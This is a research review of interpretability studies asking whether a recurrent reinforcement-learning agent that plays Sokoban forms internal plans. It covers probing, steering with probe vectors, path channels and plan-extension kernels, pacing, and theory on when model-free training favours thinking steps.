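The published tests of the Gigaflow and Tartu policies didn't look for a plan inside their networks, but researchers have looked for one inside a much smaller agent that plays Sokoban. Like those policies, it learned from reward and outputs one action at a time, so any plan it has must be in its hidden activations.

### Sokoban and the DRC

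In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares on a small walled board. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if the next square is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. If there are as many targets as boxes and that corner isn't a target, the player can no longer finish the level. A move that looks like progress can also make the level impossible to finish. For instance, pushing a box onto the nearest target can block the only corridor to another box.

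The experiments use levels from Boxoban, a dataset that Guez and colleagues released. Each level has four boxes and four targets in an area of eight by eight squares. The "unfiltered" levels come directly from a level generator. The "medium" levels are those a small trained network failed to solve in ten attempts, and the "hard" levels are those a stronger network failed to solve. An agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for every step. The reward therefore favours quick progress, even where a detour would be safer.

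The DRC's main component is the ConvLSTM, a recurrent layer whose hidden state has the same layout as the board. Each square has its own 32 numbers, which the layer updates using the numbers from that square and its immediate neighbours. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three of these layers and runs all of them three times, called ticks, before each move. The hidden state then carries over to the next move. The top layer also feeds back into the bottom one, and every square receives a rough summary of the whole board. Ordinary layers then turn the result into a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the state's value.

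Nothing in this design simulates moves or searches through them, but it suits the puzzle because the network has a separate place to store information about each square and can process that information repeatedly. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with an ordinary one, the network solved 74% of unfiltered test levels instead of 99%.

### High scores and extra time

That 99%, reached after a billion training steps, was the best result in their 2019 comparison. A ResNet, a deep network without memory, solved 96%. Networks structured specifically for planning did worse. I2A, which runs simulations with a learned model, solved 84%. ATreeC, which is structured like a search tree, solved 57%, and VIN, which imitates a classical planning algorithm, 56%.

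The DRC also generalized well to unfamiliar puzzles. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. An earlier study reported a 34% drop for I2A in the same test.

A high score on these levels is poor evidence of a stored plan, because the ResNet failed on only 4% of them even though it can't carry a plan from one move to the next.

Giving the agents extra time to think is a more informative test. Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change meanwhile, so the agents received no new information. The DRC still solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while the network with ordinary memory showed no such improvement.

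### Walking in circles

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and measured the benefit from thinking time during training. Most of it appeared within the first 70 million steps. It grew slightly until about 200 million, then stopped growing on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. They suggest that on medium levels the network had become better at judging on its own when to take more time.

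The fully trained network solved 4.7% more medium levels when it had six extra steps. On levels it solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. However, the benefit shrank slightly after 16 extra steps, and the network could solve one level with up to 16 but not with 32 or more.

This agent had no action for standing still, but it sometimes walked in a loop back to its starting point without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps.

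In this version of the game, each step carried a penalty of 0.1, so pacing in a six-step loop lost the agent 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.97, the six-step delay also reduced the present value of every later reward by 17%. Training should therefore preserve such loops only where they prevent enough failures, since the agent forfeits the reward of 10 when it fails a level.

Several experiments suggest that the agent benefits from the extra time rather than the walking. Making it stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the agent just before it would have started a loop and held it still for the length of the loop. In at least 60% of levels, at least its next 30 steps matched those it had originally taken after the loop. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving.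 The lower this penalty was, the more these agents stood still and the less they looped, while the total time they spent on both hardly changed.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that most of the loops are deliberate. That may be too strong, because the network doesn't seem to represent that it is pacing. A probe for this had an F1 score (an accuracy measure explained below) of only 31%, compared with 13% for always guessing that the agent was in a loop. Perhaps the agent wanders until its hidden state favours a particular push, and training preserved this hesitation because it was useful.

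### Could learned heuristics explain this?

Bush and colleagues ask whether the DRC plans or just relies on complex heuristics. A heuristic here is a rule that usually gives a good move without calculating its consequences, such as "don't push a box into a corner". A network could learn many such rules in a billion steps, and they would also work on new levels and levels with more boxes.

Heuristics could explain the gain from thinking time. Suppose the network has learned not to block a corridor if there is an unsolved box at the far end. To apply this rule at the entrance, it needs information about that box. Its layers pass detailed information only between neighbouring squares, so the information may take several ticks to travel round the walls. Extra time would then help the network even if it never worked out a sequence of moves.

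Bush and colleagues tested the agent on puzzles much like this. The agent starts next to a box, with a target just beyond it at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target looks attractive but cuts off another box and target at the far end. With a corridor of two squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking time. To do as well with corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares, it needed one, two and three extra thinking steps respectively. A search that works back from the far end would produce this pattern, but so would a warning signal that spreads along the corridor. Behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, so they examined the hidden state.

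### Two questions about every square

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. Because they expected any plan to be attached to individual squares, they looked for the answers to two questions about each one:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square?

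Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. To find the correct answers, the researchers let the agent finish each level and then checked what it had done. These answers were therefore not visible on the board, and the agent never received them in training.

The simplest probe used only the 32 numbers stored at one square in one layer. It had one weight for each pairing of a number with a possible answer, 160 in all. A larger probe also used the eight surrounding squares. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained probes of both sizes on the corresponding part of the original board.

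They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the answer "left", precision is the share of the probe's "left" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true "left" squares that it finds. If P is precision and R is recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The macro F1 is the average of this score over the five answers. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the agent never steps onto about 80% of the squares again. A probe that always answered "never" would be about 80% accurate but have a macro F1 of only about 18%.

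Averaging the published scores for each answer gives the following results for the third layer.

| What the probe uses | Agent's direction: hidden state | Agent's direction: board | Box's direction: hidden state | Box's direction: board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 85% | 23% | 87% | 25% |
| Three by three squares | 90% | 46% | 94% | 52% |

A square's future is clearly easier to predict from the hidden state, but the comparison favours the hidden state because the baseline probe receives only one square or a small patch of the board, while the network has already brought information from the rest of the board to that square. Adding the surrounding squares helps the hidden-state probe much less than it helps the baseline, so most of the hidden state's information about a square's future is stored at that square.

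When the researchers draw all the answers as arrows, the arrows often form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths can contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, and the agent's own route usually has more mistakes than the boxes' routes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans where the boxes will go and fills in the agent's movements afterwards.

### Fifteen extra ticks

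If the arrows belong to a plan that the network is still forming, they should become more accurate when it has extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. They applied the probes after each tick and compared the arrows with what the agent and the boxes did later. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers.

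Nothing on the board changed during that time, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation. The network probably wasn't just identifying what was on the board, because this agent received a label for every square (wall, box, target and so on) instead of an image. But it may have been working out less obvious facts about the position, such as which squares the agent could reach.

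A higher score means the arrows match the agent's later behaviour more closely. It doesn't necessarily mean the plan is better, since an agent could become more certain of a bad plan. The evidence that plans improve is that the agent solves more levels when given the same extra time.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar improvement in their separately trained network, where the decoded routes for the boxes became longer and more accurate. The agent tends to pace when its decoded plan is poor. At the start of a loop, the probe's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent wasn't pacing. The plan also improves faster during pacing, with F1 rising by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 at other times. These are averages, and the two groups overlap considerably.

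### Steering the agent onto a longer route

None of this shows that the arrows affect what the agent does. To find out, Bush and colleagues changed them. The 32 weights that a probe uses to score an answer can also serve as a vector for changing the network. If g is the activity at a square and w is the probe's vector for "down", the intervention is

g′ = g + w

This raises the probe's score for "down" by w·w, whatever the score was before. The researchers made the change in the cell state, the part of a ConvLSTM's memory that carries information from one tick to the next.

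The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, then reflected and rotated them to make 200. Without interference, the agent took the short route. At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent stepped onto it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent took the long route and solved the level. They tested the same idea in another 200 levels, where the agent could push a box along a short or a long route.

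They repeated each test with five separately trained probes and with five random vectors of similar size. The table gives the average success rate ± the standard deviation across each set of five.

| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
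| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The probe vectors did better in every case, and they worked consistently. The random vectors' success rates varied enormously, and some often sent the agent the long way round too. This may be because the researchers added the vector to every square of the short route, where almost any strong disturbance might deter the agent. For boxes, the third layer gives much the clearest result, because random vectors hardly ever worked there. In the first layer, the average gap is only 25 points.

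Another doubt is that the "never" vector might act like an imaginary wall. When Bush and colleagues used only the direction vectors, success fell much more for the agent's routes than for the boxes'. The high scores for the agent's routes therefore depend heavily on blocking the short route.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. It used 200 levels in which an obvious first push would cut off a corridor. The agent solved most of them when given extra thinking time and none without it. The researchers then added a single direction vector, with no extra thinking time and no "never" vectors. They added it either to the corridor's entrance, to indicate that the agent would walk in, or to the box beside it, to indicate that the box would go another way. With suitable settings, either change let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed.

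General disruption is unlikely to make the agent play better. The result also fits the idea that thinking time helps by improving the plan, since inserting part of the plan had a similar effect. But the location mattered. In the second layer, the vector at the entrance was highly successful, while the one at the box did no better than random vectors.

### A stricter test

Handmade levels with two convenient routes are an easy setting for steering. Taufeeque and colleagues tested steering on hard Boxoban levels, with about 24,000 trials for their main measure. Their method makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen level, and it sets the scores for the other answers to zero. They then checked whether the agent or box went in that direction.

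The intervention worked in 49.3% of trials for boxes but only 7.1% for the agent's own movements. Many of the failures with boxes occurred when the new direction would have trapped the box. Counting a trial as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without obviously trapping the box raised the rates to 82.5% and 20.7%.

The box probe is thus good evidence of a plan that affects behaviour, even on difficult levels. It also predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. The agent probe is much less convincing, because its near-perfect results in the handmade levels probably depended on having two workable routes and on repeatedly blocking one of them. The two studies used different networks but share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so they are not entirely independent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later traced the directions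 to individual channels in Taufeeque and colleagues' network.

Some interventions also show how firmly the network holds its plan. In one level with two equally good paths, the agent walked three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left. An agent committed to its first choice would have kept going right. When the researchers used the agent probe to mark one path at the first step, the agent followed that path to the end. On an almost empty board, they steered the agent along an unnecessarily long route for four steps. It followed that route while the intervention lasted, then switched to a shorter one. The switch was sensible, but it also means that the earlier plan didn't persist after the intervention ended.

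### Plans and thinking time during training

Bush and colleagues also checked when the arrows first appear. They saved a copy of the network every million training steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes for each copy. They counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy could solve with five extra thinking steps. This gain correlated strongly with the copy's probe scores. It was also larger in copies whose arrows improved more over the 15 extra ticks.

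This is what should happen if the network uses the extra time to improve its plan. But almost everything about a network improves early in training, so two unrelated abilities could easily develop together. The 50 copies also all come from a single training run, so they are less informative than they appear. Comparing many separately trained networks would be a better test, especially if some had clear arrows but didn't benefit from thinking time.

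The relationship also can't continue indefinitely. As a network gets better, fewer levels remain that it can solve only with extra time, and it may learn to take the time it needs by pacing. Either could explain why the benefit of extra time on medium levels eventually declined in Taufeeque and colleagues' network.

### Does the network evaluate its plans?

The steering experiments provide causal evidence that the agent uses its plans, and the probes and the tests with 15 extra ticks measure how plans form. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires the agent to evaluate its plans, but the evidence for that is mostly examples.

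In one of these, the decoded plan first sends a box down a short corridor, which would block the agent's way to another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows change to a longer route that leaves the corridor open. In another example, the plan first sends two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them. Bush and colleagues say that the agent "appears to" evaluate its plan and realise that it won't work.

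They give five examples of each kind, all from levels they designed to make the changes easy to see. These examples can't show how often the network corrects a bad plan or abandons a good one, or why the arrows changed. The network may have predicted that the first route would fail, or learned a rule that removes arrows from corridors of a certain shape. Causal evidence would require finding the signal that marks a plan as bad, changing it, and seeing whether the network then kept a bad plan or dropped a good one.

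Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a related signal, the value of each plan, and didn't find it. A probe of the whole hidden state could predict the critic's value estimate almost perfectly, but that estimate depends largely on how many steps remain, so the probe could have predicted it by counting the squares the agent was going to visit. Probes of individual squares were less accurate, and the researchers saw no pattern in their outputs that corresponded to different plans. The thinking time the DRC needed for a level also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

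They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't create several plans and choose the one with the highest value. It may instead keep one plan and improve it with heuristics. This doesn't directly contradict Bush and colleagues, whose definition of planning requires evaluation but not a numerical value or a choice among complete plans. A network that reroutes a box because it predicts the box will get stuck would meet that definition. So far, there is better evidence for the rerouting than for the prediction. The contrast between planning and heuristics is also less sharp here, since this network may use heuristics to build a real plan.

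Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a network internally represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one. But that network had learned to imitate the results of a tree search, so it isn't an example of planning learned from reward alone.

### The same question for AI researchers

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung describe giving this research question to AI systems. They used Station, a simulated research community in which six language-model agents run experiments, publish papers and read each other's work. The agents received a trained Sokoban player and had to find out whether it forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. They had no internet access, and Du and Chung didn't give them the original paper's results.

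Another AI system compared the agents' reports with a list of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues. Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 76%. The other AI research systems in the comparison recovered between 6% and 19%. One of the original paper's authors checked six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the automatic grading on 64 of 66 judgments.

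Station did best at finding representations of future moves and less well at explaining how plans develop and using those representations to steer the player. Du and Chung had given the agents regular prompts to review their own work and a supervisor that discouraged them from changing topic too soon. Without these, Station recovered only 58% of the findings. The decline was especially clear for interventions, because the agents often kept probing for new concepts instead of testing the ones they had found.

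This gives some support to the original analysis, since the agents reached many of the same conclusions with their own experiments, but it isn't an independent replication. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, and the original came out in 2025, so the language models may have encountered it in training. The score also counts only agreement with the original, so an agent that found good evidence against planning would have scored badly. Several of the 11 criteria describe methods, such as testing the player on levels with a short and a long route, and an equally good experiment of another kind would have received no credit on those criteria.

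The agents also proposed 24 projects that went beyond the original findings. One of the original paper's authors gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they focused on minor details. The agents missed one of the paper's main claims, that the plan grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

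## How does the Sokoban network build and revise its plan?

Bush and colleagues saw the decoded arrows grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, but a probe can't show what makes them grow. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights of the DRC(3,3) from the 2024 study of pacing. They published this work in 2025 as *Interpreting learned search* and revised it in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

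### Directions stored in channels

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 of the network's channels by hand.

In 20 of the network's 96 channels, strong activation on a square means that a box there will later move in one particular direction. Another ten represent the agent's moves in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight carry the next move to the output, and 21 have no clear meaning.

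To check the labels, they predicted each channel's activation from the current board and the moves the agent and boxes later made. For the box channels, the correlation between predicted and actual activation averaged 66%, compared with 21% from the board alone. These channels therefore contain a lot of information about the future, although the labels don't account for everything in them.

### How a route grows

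The network connects its channels with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new activation from that square and its neighbors. The network applies the same kernel to every square, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a push does in each part of the board.

Encoder kernels, which process the image of the board, start the routes. They place a short segment ahead of a box in the direction it might go, and another on the side of a target from which a box might arrive. Recurrent kernels then extend these segments. In a channel for pushing right, one kernel extends a route forwards from a box by spreading activation to the next square on the right, and another extends a route backwards from a target by spreading activation to the left. This strategy is called bidirectional search because it works from both ends until the two parts meet.

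Other kernels spread activation into a channel for a different direction, which lets a route turn. These kernels have smaller weights, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it. Walls, targets and squares next to boxes add negative activation, which keeps routes from growing into or past them.

This description fits the kernels on average better than it fits them individually. Most of the kernels that connect the channels for pushing a box down don't show the ideal pattern.

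### A worked example

The level, numbers and order of events in the following example are invented to illustrate the mechanism. The real network updates every square at once and has much messier weights.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wall | | | wall | wall |
| 2 | agent | box | | | wall |
| 3 | wall | wall | | wall | wall |
| 4 | wall | wall | | wall | wall |
| 5 | wall | wall | target | wall | wall |

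Suppose each kernel passes on 80% of a square's activation, a wall subtracts 2 when a route runs into it, and the strongest direction on a square sets the others to zero.

1. The encoder puts 1 in the "right" channel at B2, where the box is. It also puts 1 in the "down" channel at C4, because a push down from there would put the box on the target.
2. "Right" spreads forwards to C2 and "down" spreads backwards to C3, each with an activation of 0.8.
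3. "Right" reaches D2 with 0.64. "Down" reaches C2 with 0.64, but "right" already has 0.8 there and suppresses it. At this point, the plan would push the box into the dead end at D2.
4. The wall at E2 blocks any push to the right from D2, so the activation there falls to 0.64 − 2 = −1.36.
5. The backward kernel passes 80% of this, about −1.09, to "right" at C2, which falls from 0.8 to −0.29.
6. "Down" spreads from C3 to C2 again with 0.64, and this time nothing suppresses it.

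The negative activation also reaches B2, but by then it has weakened to −0.23 and leaves "right" at 0.77. The network has removed the bad end of the route and kept its beginning. The agent can now push the box right once, walk around through B1 and C1, and push it down three times.

### Two moves on the same square

Two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times, with one going right from it and the other later going down. If the two directions competed, the network could lose the later move.

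The network avoids this by keeping separate channels for different periods. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. Only the short-term channels compete. Until the agent makes the first push, to the right, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel, and the later move stays in a long-term channel. After that push, the suppression ends and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

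Together, these channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%, meaning that they rank a square where a particular move will happen above one where it won't more than 95% of the time. The plan therefore includes some timing, but only as two broad periods rather than the step-by-step list that Bush and colleagues looked for.

### From the route to the next move

To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it and move down, so one agent channel for "down" copies a box channel for "down", shifted up by one square. The agent channels also extend their own routes, which take the agent to the box.

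Four more channels, one for each direction, pick out the move on the agent's current square. Another four spread that move across the whole board, and the final layers convert it into an action. When the agent or a box moves, the encoder kernels respond to its new position and delete the completed move from the plan.

### Tests of pruning and competition

On a 20-by-20 board, Taufeeque and colleagues found pruning like that in the worked example. A route growing backwards from the target passed a junction, turned a corner and ran into a wall. Negative activation then spread back towards the junction, and the route grew along the other branch. When the researchers forced the activation near the wall to be positive, the bad route stayed in the plan and went straight through the wall.

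The earlier examples of the network changing its plan lacked this kind of causal evidence. The researchers then made the same change in 512 levels, at places where part of a route next to a negative square had lost more than half its activation. Making that square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative activation has other roles in those channels, including competition between directions.

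The evidence for competition comes mainly from a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. With the kernels between the two directions set to zero, both routes stayed active.

### Removing the network's memory

Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of selected channels to find out where the network keeps its plan. At each step, they replaced the channels' activations with those the network would have computed from only the previous observation and an empty memory. This removed anything the channels had built up over several steps but kept what the network could work out in one.

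On medium levels, erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the memory the network uses to solve these levels is therefore in the path channels.

The drop for the other 37 channels is small, but the network may still need them. Eight of them carry the next move to the output, though the network can recompute that move from the path channels at every step.

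### Changing the next move

In another test, the researchers changed the channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different action. The table compares the results with those of the earlier probes.

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next move | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
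| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Activations, using the earlier box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations, using the earlier agent probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, because those channels are only a step away from the output. The scores for the box and agent channels are more informative. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference between these two scores to the agent's two kinds of movement. When the agent is pushing a box, the box channels determine its move, so changing the agent channels has little effect. The agent channels matter only when the agent is walking without pushing, and the test included both situations. This explanation fits the mechanism, but they didn't report a separate score for walking.

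The agent channels still did much better than the agent probe, so some of the probe's weakness must have come from the probe itself, not from the lack of a plan for the agent's movements. All these scores measure a change in one action, so they don't show how often the agent would then follow an entire new route.

### Larger boards

The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. On much larger boards, its routes fade after about 10 to 15 squares because each extension passes on a little less activation. If this fading is why the network fails on those boards, stronger kernels should help.

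Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a 40-by-40 version of the level with the dead end, which the original network couldn't solve. When they multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by a constant, the network solved the level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2. The appendix also shows that with 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop on a board of this size while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. With a constant of 1.2, the network could also solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, up from 15 by 15.

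This supports the idea that fading routes limit the network, but it is weaker evidence about the path kernels in particular, because the researchers scaled all the kernels that process the hidden state. Scaling only those of the path channels didn't work as well, so other parts of the network probably help to keep a route going.

### Other training runs

Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights, to check whether the mechanism was an accident of the first network's starting weights. They used a program to label the channels. All four networks had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend routes in both directions. Most also showed a clear pattern of competition.

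The program's labels are approximate. On the hand-labelled network, it found the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%. Still, five similar results are unlikely to be an accident, though a different kind of network might not learn the same method, since all five networks have the same structure and learned the same game.

### Is this search with a world model?

*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, defines search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The Sokoban network does this on a small scale by developing alternative routes for a box and keeping one, but the analysis doesn't show it comparing complete solutions to a level.

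The network also has part of a transition model, which predicts how an action changes the state. The kernels reflect how a push moves a box one square in the direction of the push, and the negative activation reflects how a wall prevents this. A tree search would generate the whole board after each push, including the new positions of the agent and every box, but the Sokoban network considers each box separately, and no one has found a complete future board in its activations. The title of the paper's 2025 version included "a transition model and value function", while the 2026 abstract uses the more cautious phrase "part of a learned transition model".

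Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a strict standard for a model inside a network. Let r(s) be the network's internal representation of a state s. If f gives the true next state and f̂ is the network's prediction, a faithful model satisfies

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state s and action a. In other words, predicting the result of an action internally must give the same representation as taking the action and observing what happens. Different states must also have different representations. The Sokoban kernels haven't been shown to meet this standard, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to them, because they extend routes and don't predict a new state for each action.

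Failing the test wouldn't rule out planning, though. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied it to three leading systems with explicit learned models, in tasks as simple as swinging up a pendulum. None had a faithful model, yet some earned high rewards. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning is less strict, requiring only that an agent predict the consequences of its plans in some way. Extending and pruning routes meets that condition for at least one important consequence, whether a box can get through.

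### What makes one route win

The strength of a route's activation works somewhat like a value because it determines which route survives, but it isn't an estimate of the return. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with both routes two squares from the target. The network kept the longer route. When they started the longer route three squares from the target and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter route.

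The network therefore seems to favour the route that reaches the target first, even though training penalised every step. This is usually also the shorter route, because routes grow about one square at a time. The experiment helps explain why the 2024 study found no signal for the value of each plan. The slides describe what the network has as "sort of a value function".

### What remains unexplained

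The analysis explains how the network finds a path for one box much better than it explains how the network coordinates four, which is often the hard part of Sokoban. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues don't know what determines when the network switches boxes.

It is unclear why routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares instead of spreading in every direction. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Some of the unlabeled channels seem to matter on harder levels, so they may be part of the explanation.

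### What the grid contributes

The network's memory is laid out like the board, which suits these routes. A push moves a box to a neighbouring square, so one small kernel can represent its effect, and applying the kernel repeatedly produces a route. The designers didn't program any of these routes, and the network had to learn the right weights through training on reward.

Networks that solve mazes suggest how much this structure helps. In *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, early work that led to the Sokoban analysis, a recurrent convolutional network learned from solved 9-by-9 mazes and then ran on a 33-by-33 maze. It appeared to mark the start and goal as positive and the dead ends as negative, and to spread both marks along the corridors. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) compared the network DT-Net with a standard program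 that fills in dead ends. On about 143,000 mazes, the two gave the same output 98.8% of the time, including when the program was wrong.

Extra computation can help such networks too. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), networks trained on small mazes solved about half of a set of larger ones, and more than 70% with five extra rounds of computation. The maze networks learned from plan labels, so spreading marks, removing dead ends and benefiting from extra computation aren't unique to reinforcement learning, although these results don't show what reward can teach.

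A network doesn't need a memory to form this kind of plan. Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in a ResNet trained on Sokoban, where the plan improved from layer to layer. But the ResNet's layers also kept the layout of the board, so this result doesn't show whether a network without a grid would form such a plan.

The grid also makes the plan much easier to find, because researchers know which activations belong to which square. Bush and colleagues don't expect this to hold for many other agents, such as simulated robots controlled by networks with no spatial layout. For those agents, researchers would have to probe all of a layer's activations together, and would first need some idea of what a plan for moving a robot's joints might look like.

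## Under what conditions does planning emerge?

A memory laid out like the board may make routes easy to represent, but training preserves a plan only if it leads to better actions. A network that had already stored the right move for every position would gain nothing from planning. Whether planning emerges instead of a simpler solution may therefore depend on the task, the network and what the agent has already learned.

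### When reward selects thinking

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study when an agent trained on reward will stop to think. They define thinking as actions that earn no reward and leave the outside world unchanged, but lead the agent to act better afterwards.

They model this by adding a thought state, m, to the state of the world, s. At each step, the agent takes either an ordinary action, which changes s and may earn a reward but leaves m unchanged, or a thought action, which changes only m. The policy chooses the next action based on both s and m, so each thought state can switch on a different way of behaving, or sub-policy.

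The analysis assumes that a thought action always has the same effect in the same circumstances, and that the agent can always reach some reward. It also assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent might think just to delay a penalty. Finally, it assumes that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, which is reasonable for a board game but not for driving.

Under these assumptions, the best policy takes no thinking steps. If a policy took k thinking steps before a good action, every later reward would arrive k steps late, which would multiply the return by γᵏ. Since thinking doesn't change the state of the world, another policy could take the same action immediately and earn a higher return.

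Thinking can still pay while the agent is learning. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, which repeatedly calculates the values of the current policy and then switches to the action with the highest value in each state. Most model-free algorithms approximate this process. It selects a thought action leading to m′ if

γV(s, m′) > Q(s, m, a) for every ordinary action a

The left side is the value of thinking once and then following the current policy. The right side is the value of taking action a and then following the current policy with the thought state unchanged. The inequality can hold only if V(s, m′) is greater than V(s, m), so the agent must already behave better in the new thought state than in the old one. If every thought state produced the same behaviour, thinking would only cause delay. Whether thinking emerges therefore depends on the policy the agent starts with.

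In the paper's example, an agent in a corridor gets a reward at the right-hand end. It has two thought states, and it initially walks left in the first and right in the second. Suppose it is in the first state, five moves from a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. Thinking, which switches it to the second state, is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A single step to the right is worth nothing, because the agent would then turn back. The first round of policy iteration therefore selects thinking. In later rounds, the agent learns to walk right in the first state too, starting with the squares nearest the goal. Walking there directly is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66, so the agent eventually stops thinking.

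By the same reasoning, a learning agent should keep thinking as long as another thought improves its behaviour enough to outweigh the delay.

Thinking can also help an agent find rewards in the first place. Suppose random exploration finds the goal at least 1% of the time in the first thought state and at least 20% of the time in the second. If the agent has at least a 10% chance of switching to the second state, its chance of success by that route is at least 2%. Hanna and Corrado prove that in such cases thought actions lower an upper bound on the problem's "effective horizon", a measure of how hard it is to learn.

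### A thought for each corner

The theory came from work on language models that learn through reward to write out their reasoning. To test one of its conditions, Hanna and Corrado gave 11 open-source language models sums of five four-digit numbers, without further training. When they added partial sums to the prompt, every model became more accurate, in one case going from 0.9% to 95.2%. The models had only two numbers left to add and did not have to produce the partial sums themselves. The result shows that a better thought state was available, as the theory requires, but not that the models would have found it.

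The researchers also built an example without language, in a five-by-five grid. Besides moving, the agent could output A, B or C, none of which affected the grid. A stood for going to the bottom right corner, B for going to the top left, and C for going to the bottom right and then the top left. They first trained a network to imitate an agent that switched randomly between tasks A and B. The network's input included its own earlier actions, so outputting A made it more likely to walk to the bottom right.

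They then trained the network on task C, using only a reward of 1 for success. They compared agents with and without the imitation training, and with and without the ability to output letters. The agent with both learned by far the fastest. After training, it would output A, walk to the bottom right, output B and walk to the top left. The two agents without imitation training learned nothing, because they almost never received the reward.

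The agent with imitation training but no letters also learned, though much more slowly. After moving down two or three times in a row, it was likely to continue to the bottom right, so its own movements could partly serve the function of a thought.

This is a controlled test of the theory, but the agent had learned its two routes from optimal examples, which are close to plan labels. It learned only how to combine them from reward. The agent also had no need to predict where A or B would lead, so it may only have learned to trigger two habits in the right order. Hanna and Corrado say that their thought actions involve no look-ahead. Like decision-time planning, though, thought actions improve the agent's choice in its current state.

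### Applying the theory to Sokoban

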